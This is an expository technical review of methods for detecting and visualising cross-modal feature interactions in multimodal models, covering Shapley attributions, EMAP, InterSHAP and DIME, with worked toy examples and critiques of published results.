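# Visual inspection tools for cross-modal feature interactions in multimodal models

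## What a cross-modal interaction is

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in several kinds of input at once, called modalities, such as text, images, audio or tables of measurements. Such models answer questions about photographs, find pictures that fit a caption and flag abusive posts that put words on an image. A cross-modal interaction occurs when a model's output depends on the combination of inputs in a way that no single input explains.

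Researchers have built many tools to find and draw these interactions in trained models. Some colour the parts of an image that work together with a chosen word. Others display the internal weights that carry information between text and image, or offer an interactive page for moving between examples. Some measures instead give one number for how much a model relies on interactions overall. Researchers build these tools partly because they suspect that a model given an image and a question may not use both. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that a method that ignored the images did very well on an early visual question-answering challenge.

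### Models and input units

Three designs come up again and again. A fusion model processes the modalities jointly before it predicts. *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes two well-known ones: LXMERT, which runs text and image through separate encoders and then through a joint one, and ViLT, which puts pieces of the image and words into a single transformer from the start. (A transformer is a neural network that repeatedly updates a list of vectors by mixing into each one some information from the others. Attention is the name of the mixing step.)

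A dual encoder, such as CLIP, keeps the modalities separate until the end. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the text into a vector, and the output is the similarity of the two. *EffiMiniVLM* (2026) attributes the design's popularity to its efficiency, since the two networks run independently and a search engine can compute its image vectors in advance.

A generative vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. According to *LRCP* (2026), in most current ones a vision encoder extracts features from the image, a projector maps those features into the language model's vector space, and the language model processes them together with the text and writes its answer token by token. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

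All the methods explain a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the logit, the raw score that a logistic function converts into a probability. For a dual encoder it is the similarity, and for a generative model it is often the logarithm of the answer's probability.

The methods also need the input divided into units. An input unit is the smallest part that a method scores, such as a word token, a square patch of an image, or a time step in a recording. A visualization of the model's behaviour can't show finer detail than these units. Patches are commonly 16 by 16 pixels. Older systems instead used regions from an object detector. Vo (2026) notes in *From Pixels to Prompts* that these regions correspond to candidate objects, which helps when a task is about objects, but that they can miss the wider scene.

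### One score per unit

The usual heatmap shows first-order attributions. It gives each unit one importance score and colours the unit by that score. There are three common ways to compute the scores.

Gradients measure how fast the output changes when a unit changes very slightly. They take little compute, but they describe the model only very close to the input.

Masking replaces a unit with a neutral stand-in, called the reference input, and measures how much the output changes. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, use a black image and a row of padding tokens as reference inputs. Masking is convenient because it needs no access to the model's internals, but a half-masked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

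Shapley values come from game theory and build on masking. To compute them, we start from the reference input, add the real units one at a time in random order, and record how much each addition changes the output. A unit's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders, as *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) sets out. The values add up to the difference between the output on the full input and the output on the reference, and a unit that never changes the output gets zero.

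### Non-additivity and the mixed difference

Write f(t, v) for the model's output on text t and image v. The model is additive if two functions exist, one per modality, such that for every text and every image

f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v).

The model has a cross-modal interaction if no such g and h exist. Hessel and Lee use this definition, as do Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) in *MULTIVIZ*, a toolkit for visualising multimodal models. An additive model in effect sums the scores of a text-only model and an image-only model. A linear model over concatenated text and image features is also additive, even though it takes both as input.

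The idea of an interaction is older than multimodal models and applies to groups of variables of any size. A group interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one variable in the group. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) points out that three variables can therefore interact as a group only if every pair among them also interacts.

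To test for an interaction, pick a reference text t₀ and a reference image v₀ and compute the mixed difference:

f(t, v) − f(t, v₀) − f(t₀, v) + f(t₀, v₀).

The mixed difference is the output with both units present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. If f is additive, the g and h terms cancel and the difference is zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, interpret this geometrically. The four outputs are plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle, and the mixed difference is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points.

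One of their examples, ReLU(x₁ + x₂), shows how much the mixed difference can depend on the reference. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If each input moves from −1 to 1, the four heights are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the mixed difference is 2. If each moves from 0 to 1, the heights are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the mixed difference is 0. The function contains an interaction, but the second choice of corners doesn't reveal it. A single zero therefore doesn't establish additivity, which requires a zero for every text and every image.

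For smooth functions, Liang and colleagues also define an interaction as a non-zero second derivative, taken once with respect to each unit. They call this condition necessary and sufficient, but it can miss interactions in networks built from ReLUs. For example, the second derivative of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is zero everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, where it does not exist. The mixed difference still detects this interaction because it does not use derivatives.

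When the two units are a single word and a single patch, the rest of the caption and image can either stay as they are or be replaced with the reference, and the result may depend on this choice. Checking one pair thoroughly would mean trying every combination of the other units, which is infeasible for inputs of realistic size.

### A compliment and a skunk

*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) introduced a data set of memes. In a well-known example from the paper, a sentence complimenting someone's smell and a picture of a skunk are each harmless alone but mean together. If roses replace the skunk, the meme is harmless.

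Suppose a classifier scores insults in logits, and its scores for two captions and two pictures are these:

| | Rose | Skunk |
|---|---|---|
| "good morning" | 0 | 0 |
| "you smell wonderful" | 0 | 4 |

With "good morning" and the rose as references, the mixed difference is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, so the entire score comes from the interaction.

A second, cruder classifier adds 2 for the smell caption whatever the picture, and 2 for the skunk whatever the caption. Its scores are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so its mixed difference is zero. The two classifiers agree on the insult but disagree on the compliment with the rose, which the second classifier scores 2.

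The two classifiers have the same Shapley values. In the first, adding the caption changes the score by 0 if the skunk picture hasn't been added yet and by 4 if it has, which averages to 2. The same is true of adding the picture. In the crude classifier, adding either one changes the score by 2 regardless of order. Both classifiers therefore produce the same two heatmaps, with 2 on the caption and 2 on the picture.

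Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the Shapley value splits the output evenly among the inputs whenever the output is zero unless all of them are present. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* a formula for a close relative of the Shapley value, in which a unit's first-order score is its own effect plus a fixed fraction of every pair score it takes part in. With the fraction at one half, the first classifier gives 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 and the crude one gives 2 + ½ · 0 = 2, so the terms cannot be recovered from the sum.

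Masking one input at a time is slightly more informative. Removing either the caption or the skunk lowers the first classifier's score by 4 points. These drops add up to 8, but the classifier had only 4 points to lose, so the two inputs must interact. The heatmap alone doesn't show this, because an additive classifier with scores 0, 4, 4 and 8 would produce the same one. The problem gets worse with more units. For example, a model might receive the caption "a cup and a plate" and a picture of both. One model adds 2 points when the word "cup" occurs with the cup patch, and 2 more when "plate" occurs with the plate patch. A miswired model adds 2 points for "cup" with the plate and 2 for "plate" with the cup. Both output 4. In both models, all four units have a Shapley value of 1, and removing any one of them lowers the output by 2. No method that assigns one score per unit from this evidence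 can show which model pairs the words with the wrong objects.

Recent tools still do this kind of splitting, sometimes for good reasons. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) attributes the answers of generative models to image and text tokens. It masks the tokens of each modality, measures the drop in log-probability, and uses Shapley values to divide the joint contribution between the two modalities. Some division is necessary to rank image and text tokens on a common scale. However, any amount of the resulting image share, from none to all, could come from interaction with the text.

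### The answer depends on the output scale

The crude classifier is additive in logits. Its users may well look at probabilities instead, or only at the final label.

| Output of the crude classifier | Neither | Caption only | Skunk only | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.28 |
| Log-probability | −0.693 | −0.127 | −0.127 | −0.018 | −0.46 |
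| Label (1 if the logit is above 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model is the same in every row, but the scale determines whether there is an interaction and which sign it has. On the probability scale, the first piece of evidence adds 0.38 and the second adds only 0.10 because a probability cannot exceed 1, and this smaller increase appears as a negative interaction. On the label scale, the cut-off at 3 produces a positive interaction.

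This problem also arises with real data in genetics. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) examined whether genetic effects on height differ between the sexes in about 300,000 people. The interaction was highly significant when height was measured in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹), but no longer significant on a logarithmic scale (p = 0.09). This is probably because a variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres in men, who are taller on average. Across 32 traits, 46% of the interactions with sex lost significance under some power transformation of the trait.

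Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. If a caption raises the score next to one picture and lowers it next to another, no such transformation can remove the reversal, a rule that *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* takes from measurement theory. The first skunk classifier's interaction also remains, because three of its scores are equal and the fourth is higher, and the transformation keeps them that way.

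The choice of scale matters in practice when comparing tools. Tsang and colleagues work on logits, as do Hessel and Lee, while Baniecki and colleagues use cosine similarity and *Tracing the Evidence* uses log-probability. Two of these could disagree about the same model without either being wrong. The same choice arises when testing pairs of drugs for synergy. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends logits as the default for outputs between 0 and 1, plus a second scale as a check when the right one is uncertain. This seems sensible for classifiers too.

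### Why dual encoders always interact

A dual encoder's output is a dot product, g(a) · h(b), where g(a) is the image's vector and h(b) the text's. (Cosine similarity is the same thing after scaling both vectors to length 1.) Put this into the mixed difference, with references a₀ and b₀, and it factorises:

(g(a) − g(a₀)) · (h(b) − h(b₀)).

The interaction is the dot product of the image vector's change from its reference and the text vector's change from its own. It is zero only if the two changes are at right angles. Moeller and colleagues say more generally that every term in the score multiplies something from the image with something from the text.

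A dual encoder can be additive. If each image has the vector (u, 1) and each text has the vector (1, w), their dot product is u + w. Such a model would be useless for search because each image adds the same constant to every caption's score, so the captions rank in the same order for every image. A model that picks different captions for different images must therefore include a cross-modal interaction.

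For CLIP and similar models, the useful question is which words interact with which patches, and how strongly, not whether the modalities interact at all. Baniecki and colleagues count 196 patches and 30 text tokens in one common version of CLIP, which makes 5,880 token-patch pairs for a single image and caption.

### Attention, matching, reasoning and accuracy

Interaction between modalities can exist without attention between them, and attention does not guarantee interaction. Attention weights record how much one unit's vector draws on another's inside the network. CLIP has no attention between text and image, but the two still interact. In a fusion model whose attention weights barely change with the caption, each word receives the same fixed summary of the picture. If the final layers then only add their inputs, the output is additive despite the attention.

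Matching words to objects is at most a special case of interaction. In the skunk example, the word "smell" interacts with the animal, though no word names the skunk. Conversely, a classifier that adds 2 points for the word "skunk" and 2 points for a picture of one is additive, so the word and the picture don't interact even though they match. A map that links each noun to its object may accurately show what a retrieval model does, but it is the wrong thing to expect from a model that detects sarcasm.

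Reasoning across modalities is harder to separate because it has no agreed definition that Hessel and Lee know of. For the sake of argument, they define it as computing logical functions of the inputs. They report that with one yes-or-no feature per modality, an additive model can perfectly fit 14 of the 16 possible functions. The exceptions are XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true, and XNOR, which is true when the inputs agree.

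"Fit" here has to mean that the additive score falls on the correct side of a cut-off, because only six of the 16 functions are exactly additive: the two constants, each input by itself, and each input's negation. AND, the skunk classifier's function, has a mixed difference of 1, so an additive score fits it only with a cut-off, as in the last row of the table above. No cut-off works for XOR. Any additive score satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), and XOR would need both terms on the right to be above the cut-off and both on the left to be below it.

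Additive models quickly become inadequate as problems grow. With three binary features per modality, Hessel and Lee sampled over 5 million random logical circuits and found none that an additive model could fit perfectly. The sample covers only a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ possible functions of six binary inputs. Exceptions exist, since any function of the caption alone is additive, but they must be rare. Approximate fits also got worse as the number of features grew, while the same learning algorithm without the additive restriction fitted every circuit.

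The cut-off also matters for the hateful memes. For the multimodal cases, Kiela and colleagues added a harmless variant with a new picture and another with a new text, and they conclude that a system has to be multimodal to solve the task. A system does have to use both inputs, but this doesn't imply that it needs their interaction. An additive score can correctly classify any one meme and its two variants if it gives 2 points each to the original text and picture, gives 0 to the replacements, and sets the cut-off at 3.

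Finally, an interaction may be present without improving accuracy, though on some tasks accuracy depends entirely on it. Hessel and Lee built a synthetic task in which the label is the sign of the dot product of two hidden vectors, one per "modality". A linear model got 52.8% right, close to guessing, while a small neural network got 99.0%. The contribution of interactions is less clear on real tasks. On the hateful memes, averaging the scores of a text model and an image model gave 63.2% accuracy, against 62.8% for text alone. The best fusion model reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. The fusion model's lead could come from interactions, but it could also come from better features or luckier tuning. When Hessel and Lee replaced the predictions of strong interactive models with their closest additive approximation, a procedure they call EMAP, performance barely changed on six of seven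 ordinary classification tasks.

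## Measuring how much a model relies on interactions

Hessel and Lee's EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection) compares a trained model with its own additive approximation, so differences in features or tuning can't affect the result. If the approximation is less accurate than the original model, interactions were contributing to the model's accuracy.

### Removing the interactions from a model

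EMAP starts from N test examples, each a text with its own image. The model scores every text with every image, which gives an N × N table of logits with one row per text and one column per image. (With several classes there is one table per class.) A row's average is the typical score of that text across all the images, and a column's average is the typical score of that image across all the texts. For each original example, EMAP then computes

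additive prediction = row average + column average − grand mean,

where the grand mean is the average of the whole table.

Subtracting the grand mean corrects a double count. If the model is additive, with scores g(t) + h(v), the row average is g(t) plus the mean of h, and the column average is h(v) plus the mean of g. The two means add up to the grand mean, so EMAP returns an additive model's predictions unchanged. One equation in Hessel and Lee's paper has a plus sign before the grand mean, but their algorithm has the correct minus. Hessel and Lee prove that EMAP's predictions are closer to the model's scores than any other additive predictions, measured by squared error over the whole table.

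Here is the first skunk classifier again, with the averages filled in:

| | Rose | Skunk | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good morning" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "you smell wonderful" | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Column average | 0 | 2 | 1 |

For the insult, the additive prediction is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The model's score is 4, so the interaction is 1.

The mixed difference for the same pair was 4. EMAP's remainder is also a mixed difference, but it uses averages over the data instead of a reference text and image. The whole score counts as interaction when the references are a harmless caption and a rose. Against the data averages, the smell caption and the skunk each raise the expected score on their own, which leaves only 1 point as interaction.

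The additive predictions for the other three pairs are −1, 1 and 1. With a cut-off at 2, the additive version gives all four pairs the same labels as the original, so EMAP would show no loss of accuracy. With a cut-off at 3.5, the additive version would miss the insult. Unchanged accuracy means that the interactions didn't change the decisions, but they could still be large.

### What EMAP found in 2020

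Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks that need interactions. On their synthetic dot-product task, EMAP cut the neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They then used VQA2 and GQA, two question-answering data sets whose makers balanced them so that models using only the question or only the image would do poorly. EMAP cut LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% on VQA2 and 18.1% on GQA, so the additive version still gets some useful information from the separate inputs.

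The other seven tasks used posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, which nobody had balanced in this way. Models had to predict things like a post's intent, sentiment or popularity. On six of these tasks, applying EMAP lowered the best interactive model's score by at most 0.2 points, and raised it slightly on one of them. On the seventh task, which was about how a tweet's text and image relate, the F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell by 2.4 points, from 53.4 to 51.0.

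Comparing the accuracy of two models can overstate how much one relies on interactions between text and image. On one of the Twitter sentiment tasks, a linear model, which is additive, reached 76.1% accuracy, and a support vector machine that can multiply features together reached 80.9%. The EMAP version of the support vector machine still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its lead came from better use of each modality separately, probably because it can also multiply text features by other text features.

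These results don't show that the six tasks need no interactions, because a model that never learned a useful interaction performs no worse when EMAP removes interactions. Hessel and Lee suggest that their models might have missed useful interactions because learning them may take a lot of data, and six of the seven data sets had about 4,000 posts or fewer. The Reddit set had 87,200 posts and gave the same result, so if lack of data was the obstacle, even that was too little. They also suggest that the models may have processed the single modalities too poorly. For example, a model can't learn how a skunk in an image changes the caption's meaning if it can't recognise the skunk.

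The results also cover only models available in 2020, but the suspicion behind EMAP is still relevant. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) report in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that vision-language models can often answer questions about images from the text alone.

EMAP can also identify individual examples where removing the interactions changes the predicted label. A later method, DIME, explains individual predictions by similarly separating each modality's own contribution from the interactions between modalities.

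### Pairs that never occur

With 500 examples, the table has 250,000 cells, but only 500 of them hold pairs from the data. In the others, the model may have to answer a question about a bus from a photograph of a kitchen.

The additive approximation has to be fitted to mismatched pairs as well as real ones to separate the text's contribution from the image's. With only real pairs, if every text occurs once, a function of the text alone can reproduce the model's output for each example, so every model would appear additive.

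A drawback of EMAP is that its averages depend on inputs the model wasn't trained on. If the model gives flat, uninformative scores whenever the question doesn't fit the picture, the row averages contain less information than the questions really carry, and EMAP attributes too much of the lost accuracy to the missing interactions. The VQA2 result may reflect this problem. LXMERT's additive version got 40.5%, while Hessel and Lee cite 44.3% for a model given only the question. An additive model with access to both inputs should do at least as well as that. This is weak evidence, though, because the two figures come from different models and different test examples.

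The table also takes a lot of computation, so Hessel and Lee recommend computing it only on the evaluation set, or on repeated random samples of about 500 examples from that set if it is large.

### InterSHAP

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2025) introduces InterSHAP, which estimates what share of a model's output comes from interactions between modalities and needs no labels. It treats each modality as a single unit, so it can't show which words interact with which image patches.

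With two modalities, InterSHAP needs the model's output for four combinations: both inputs, the text alone, the image alone, and neither. The original version masks a modality by substituting the same modality from other training examples and averaging the outputs over several draws. Let T be the effect of adding the text alone, V the effect of adding the image alone, and I the mixed difference. The three add up to the total change in output, and the score is

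InterSHAP = |I| / (|T| + |V| + |I|).

The Shapley interaction index generalises I to more modalities. For each pair of modalities, it averages the mixed difference over the possible combinations of the others.

With "good morning" and the rose as references, the first skunk classifier has T = 0, V = 0 and I = 4, so its score is 100%. The crude one has T = 2, V = 2 and I = 0, so its score is 0%. InterSHAP thus distinguishes two models that have identical Shapley values. But if averages over the four pairs replace the references, the first classifier has T = V = I = 1 for the insult, and its score drops to 33%.

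Wenderoth and colleagues tested the measure on synthetic data in which the label is the XOR of two random bits, hidden in long vectors. For a network that receives both vectors joined together, InterSHAP was 0.2% when one modality held both bits and 98.0% when each modality held one. It was 38.6% when both modalities held both bits. This case has no known right answer, because the network can use either copy or mix them. For a network that joined the modalities only before its last layer, InterSHAP was 0.5% when each modality held one bit, which is also sensible because that network had failed to learn the task.

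### When interactions cancel

The global InterSHAP score averages T, V and I over the data set *before* taking absolute values. Interactions of opposite sign can therefore cancel.

Suppose a model scores a post +1 if the moods of its text and image disagree and −1 if they agree, which is XOR with different labels. All four combinations of moods occur equally often. If masking averages over the data, the output is 0 whenever at least one modality is missing, so the mixed difference equals the score, which is +1 for half the posts and −1 for the other half. The score depends entirely on the interaction between modalities, but the average interaction is zero, as are the averages of T and V. The formula therefore gives 0/0, and on real data small random deviations from zero would determine the result. Taking each post's absolute values before averaging gives 100%.

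InterSHAP probably reached 98% on XOR because of the choice of output. Wenderoth and colleagues explain the highest class probability. If this is the probability of whichever class the model picks for the full input, it is near 1 with both modalities and near ½ otherwise. Every mixed difference is then about +½, so the differences don't cancel. They can cancel when the output is a regression score or the probability of a fixed class such as "hateful".

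Wenderoth and colleagues deliberately let opposing effects cancel so that the score isn't inflated. This is reasonable, because random errors also have both signs, and taking absolute values turns all of them into apparent interaction. Their local version computes the share for each example and then averages the shares. On a second synthetic data set, in a case where only one modality mattered and the score should have been close to zero, the global score was 2.6% and the local score was 9.3%. Averaging before computing the share can hide real interactions, but averaging afterward can count noise as interaction, so a reported score means little unless the reader knows which order was used.

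### The glioma study

*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (Swift, Ye and O'Reilly, 2026) applied the measure to models that predict how long patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, survive. Each of the 575 patients had a microscope slide of the tumour and measurements of gene activity (RNA). Four fusion models received the same two vectors per patient, one for each modality. The C-index in the table is the probability that a model correctly ranks two random patients by survival.

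| Fusion model | C-index | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Joined vectors and a plain network | 0.636 | 4.82% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.03% |
| Bilinear (multiplies the two vectors) | 0.819 | 3.72% |
| Gated (weights the two vectors) | 0.807 | 4.45% |

In all four models, the slide accounted for roughly 40% of the output and RNA for roughly 55%. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better models gained by adding up complementary signals, and that they showed no more interaction than the weaker ones.

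They measured the logarithm of the risk because converting it to the risk itself would create interactions that the network had not learned. They also took absolute values for each patient, which avoids the cancellation problem.

The InterSHAP score depended heavily on the choice of reference. For the cross-attention model, it was 3.03% when the average vector replaced a missing modality, 3.51% when another patient's vector did, and 12.13% when zeros did. Swift and colleagues attribute the higher score to the zeros, which are unlike anything the model normally receives, and warn that high scores elsewhere may have the same cause.

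Using the average as the reference also biases the score. For example, a model might multiply two numbers that are both 1 on average. For a patient whose values are both 1.1, each input alone raises the output from 1 to 1.1, and together they raise it to 1.21. T and V are then 0.1 each and I is 0.01, so InterSHAP is under 5%, even though the model only multiplies. With zero as the reference, the score would be 100%. Swift and colleagues count the bilinear model's 3.72% as evidence for additive integration, but a multiplying model can easily score this low if patients stay close to the average.

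The evidence linking better performance to less interaction is weak. It comes from only four models and depends mainly on the plain network, which performed poorly, but a more careful tuning procedure raised that network's C-index to 0.71. In ten-fold cross-validation, the same design had an InterSHAP of 1.05% instead of 4.82%, a larger difference than any between the four models. The paper's formulas add further doubt. Their T and V each already include half of the interaction, so pure XOR would score 33%, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7%. The code presumably computes something other than the printed formula.

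The finding that overall interaction is low is better supported, at least for patients near the average and for interaction after encoding. Each encoder processed only one modality, and the image encoder reduced a whole slide to one average vector, so local details that a tissue pattern and a gene would need to interact may have been lost before fusion. Swift and colleagues leave open whether training the encoders together would produce more interaction, and they had no second group of patients to check the result.

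They also found that patients with above-median interaction scores had a median survival of 33.6 months, compared with 114.0 months for the rest. They caution against interpreting this difference as biological, because the score is a function of the model's own predictions, which already correlate with survival.

### Does a higher score mean more interaction?

Two papers from autumn 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, use InterSHAP to argue that a new training method makes models combine modalities more.

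*MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds two penalties during training. The first applies when swapping one modality changes the prediction too much, and the second when the joint prediction doesn't beat the average of the single-modality predictions by a set margin. InterSHAP was higher than with an earlier training method on three data sets: 10.31% versus 5.22% on emotional speech videos, 9.16% versus 4.74% on audio-visual events, and 18.21% versus 12.10% on human actions.

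The logits of these models probably contain no cross-modal interactions. Each encoder sees one modality, and the default fusion module is a single linear layer over the joined features, so the logits are additive whatever the training method. InterSHAP would be exactly zero on the logits. The scores must therefore come from another scale, presumably the class probabilities that Wenderoth and colleagues use. The softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, can create interactions by itself, as with the crude skunk classifier.

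That classifier's InterSHAP is 0% on logits but 27% on probabilities. If the caption and the skunk each add 1 point to the logit instead of 2, the score on probabilities is 15%. Doubling this additive model's logits therefore nearly doubles its InterSHAP on probabilities, even though it only makes the model more confident.

The training method of Chen and colleagues could well have this effect. Suppose two single-modality predictors each give the correct one of two classes a probability of 80%. Averaging their probabilities gives 80%, but adding their logits gives 94%, which exceeds the average by more than the required margin. An additive model can therefore satisfy the penalty meant to encourage synergy. The penalty on sensitivity to single modalities may also raise the InterSHAP score by shrinking T and V, because the score is the interaction's share of the total. If T, V and I go from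 5, 4 and 1 to 2, 2 and 1, the score doubles from 10% to 20% while the interaction stays the same.

As further evidence, Chen and colleagues report the accuracy of the joint prediction on examples that every single-modality predictor gets wrong. On the emotion videos, with the simpler of two sets of encoders, this accuracy rose from 10.13% to 18.35%. But an additive model can also get such examples right. If the sound slightly favours anger over fear and the picture slightly favours sadness over fear, the sum can favour fear. The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a transformer, which can produce interactions in the logits, but for those models they report this accuracy rather than InterSHAP.

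Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in this respect in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, because their models fuse the modalities in transformers. They trained the models with and without a component meant to encourage synergy, using 15 random seeds. With the component, InterSHAP rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour data set (p = 0.018) and from 1.34% to 2.54% on intensive-care records (p = 0.003). The scores were too noisy to compare on two smaller data sets, including one about sarcasm, where one would particularly expect interactions to matter.

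Wen and colleagues don't make the order of averaging in InterSHAP clear, and the softmax may also contribute to their scores. The results across seeds make it unlikely that chance explains the increase, but they don't show that the extra interaction is useful. In a separate comparison, the synergy component raised accuracy on the humour data from 63.8% to 65.4%, but this gain could have come from better features within each modality. Running EMAP on both versions would help show whether it did.

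### Accuracy or share of the output

| | EMAP | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Accuracy with and without interactions | Interactions' share of the output |
| Output scale in the original paper | Logits | Highest class probability |
| Stand-in for a missing modality | Every other example in the test set | Random training examples |
| Model runs for N examples | N² | A fixed number per example |
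| Needs labels | Yes, to compute accuracy | No |

The two measures can disagree in either direction. The first skunk classifier has an InterSHAP of 100% with harmless references, but removing its interactions with EMAP doesn't reduce its accuracy if the cut-off is 2. Conversely, suppose every caption adds 5 points relative to a blank input, every picture subtracts 5, and an interaction of +1 or −1 decides the label. The interaction's share is 1/11, or about 9%, but if neither input alone predicts the interaction's sign, the model can only guess the label without it.

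EMAP is therefore better for testing whether interactions help a model get answers right. InterSHAP suits unlabelled data and cases where wrong predictions need explaining as much as correct ones. Both methods describe a trained model, whereas information-theoretic measures of synergy quantify how much of the label can be learned only from both modalities together.

Beyond two modalities, the computation EMAP requires grows much faster than InterSHAP's. Wenderoth and colleagues list EMAP as limited to two modalities, whereas Hessel and Lee say it extends easily to three or more. The extension is easy to define, but with three modalities, EMAP's full table for 500 examples has 125 million cells. InterSHAP goes from four combinations per example to eight.

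## Separating the interaction part of a single prediction

For each example, EMAP leaves a remainder, the part of the score that its additive approximation can't reproduce. This single number shows how much the interaction raised or lowered the score, but not which parts of the image or text were responsible. Two methods visualize those parts for a single prediction. DIME splits the model's output into additive and interaction components and makes heatmaps of both. The MultiViz toolkit uses second derivatives to find the parts of an image that interact with one chosen word.

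### How DIME splits the output

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, write the logit of an answer as

f(t, v) = g(t) + h(v) + r(t, v),

where r is the interaction part. This equation alone doesn't fix r, because any function of the text could move from g into r. They therefore require that r average to zero over all texts for every image, and over all images for every text.

Only one r meets these conditions. Averaging the equation over texts, over images or over both removes r, so f and g(t) + h(v) have the same row averages, column averages and grand mean. EMAP's formula uses only these averages and returns any additive function unchanged, so it must give g(t) + h(v), and r is the rest. (A constant can still move between g and h, but their sum stays the same.)

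The split is unique only for a given collection of texts and images. In the first skunk classifier, r was 1 for the insult when all four pairs were equally common. If only one caption in ten is about smell and one picture in ten shows a skunk, r rises to 3.24, though the classifier is the same.

DIME visualises the two parts with LIME, a widely used explainer that needs only the model's outputs. LIME divides an input into units, perturbs random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which units were perturbed. Each unit is coloured by its weight in the linear model, green if it supports the answer and red if it counts against it. For each part, DIME runs LIME on one modality at a time and holds the other constant, which gives four heatmaps for the two modalities.

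If LIME uses the same perturbations and keeps the same units in each fit, a region's weight in the ordinary LIME heatmap of the whole model is the sum of its additive weight and its interaction weight. This is because the additive and interaction parts sum to the model's output for every perturbed input, and a least-squares fit preserves sums. The additive weight is the region's average effect across all the sampled questions. The interaction weight is the region's effect under the actual question minus that average.

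For example, replacing the skunk with a rose lowers the first classifier's score by 4 points under the smell caption and by 0 under "good morning", or 2 on average. The skunk's additive weight is therefore 2, and its interaction weight under the smell caption is 4 − 2 = 2. In the crude classifier, the same replacement always lowers the score by 2 points, so the additive weight is 2 and the interaction weight is 0. DIME thus distinguishes the two classifiers, even though their Shapley heatmaps are identical.

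### The glass table

The main example in Lyu and colleagues' paper is a photograph of a glass table, a bottle and a wine glass. When asked what the table is made of, LXMERT answers "glass". The ordinary LIME heatmap marks the bottle and parts of the table. The additive heatmap of the image marks the bottle, the wine glass and the table, all of which suggest "glass" regardless of the question. The interaction heatmap marks only the table.

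The pictures support the conclusion that the question makes the table count for more than it usually does, while the bottle still contributes on its own. Lyu and colleagues go too far in concluding that we can be certain the model's reason for answering "glass" is the table and not the bottle. The model's answer depends on the sum of the additive and interaction parts, and the bottle contributes to the additive part. The ordinary heatmap also marks the bottle. If LXMERT had ignored the bottle under this question, a negative interaction weight would have cancelled the bottle's additive weight, and the heatmap would not mark it.

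### What the split costs

Computing r for one input requires averaging over an N × N table of model outputs. Explaining one example with LIME requires r for each of S perturbed inputs, so a direct implementation would take S × N² model runs.

Lyu and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing the table once for N examples and storing it. Perturbing one example's image changes only that image's column, so each perturbation needs N new runs. With 100 examples and 1,000 perturbations, the table takes 10,000 runs, and the two image heatmaps for one example take another 100,000. The direct method would take 10 million runs. The two text heatmaps need a separate set of perturbations.

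Adding a third modality increases the computation as much as it does for EMAP. The remainder would then mix pairwise interactions with interactions among all three modalities, and DIME cannot separate them. DIME also needs a graded score for every answer. Lyu and colleagues tried it on a symbolic question-answering model that outputs only its chosen answer. They scored that answer as 1 and all others as −1, but DIME often failed to produce meaningful results because the perturbations didn't change the answer.

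### Tests of DIME

Lyu and colleagues first tested the split on synthetic data with known contributions. Each example has two vectors of ten random numbers each. The label is the sign of the sum of all 20 numbers and the dot product of the vectors. A vector's additive contributions are its own values, and its interaction contributions are the products of the two vectors' matching elements. A small network learned the task with 97.3% accuracy. The table shows the correlation between the correct contributions and the heatmaps of the first vector, averaged over 1,000 test examples.

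| Correct contributions | DIME, additive | DIME, interaction | Ordinary LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own values | 0.982 | 0.027 | 0.700 |
| Products | −0.001 | 0.960 | 0.627 |

The second vector gave similar results, with correlations of 0.979 and 0.947 for the matching pairs. The correlations for ordinary LIME are about what one would expect if its heatmap is the sum of the other two, because the sum of two unrelated quantities with equal spread has a correlation of 0.71 with each.

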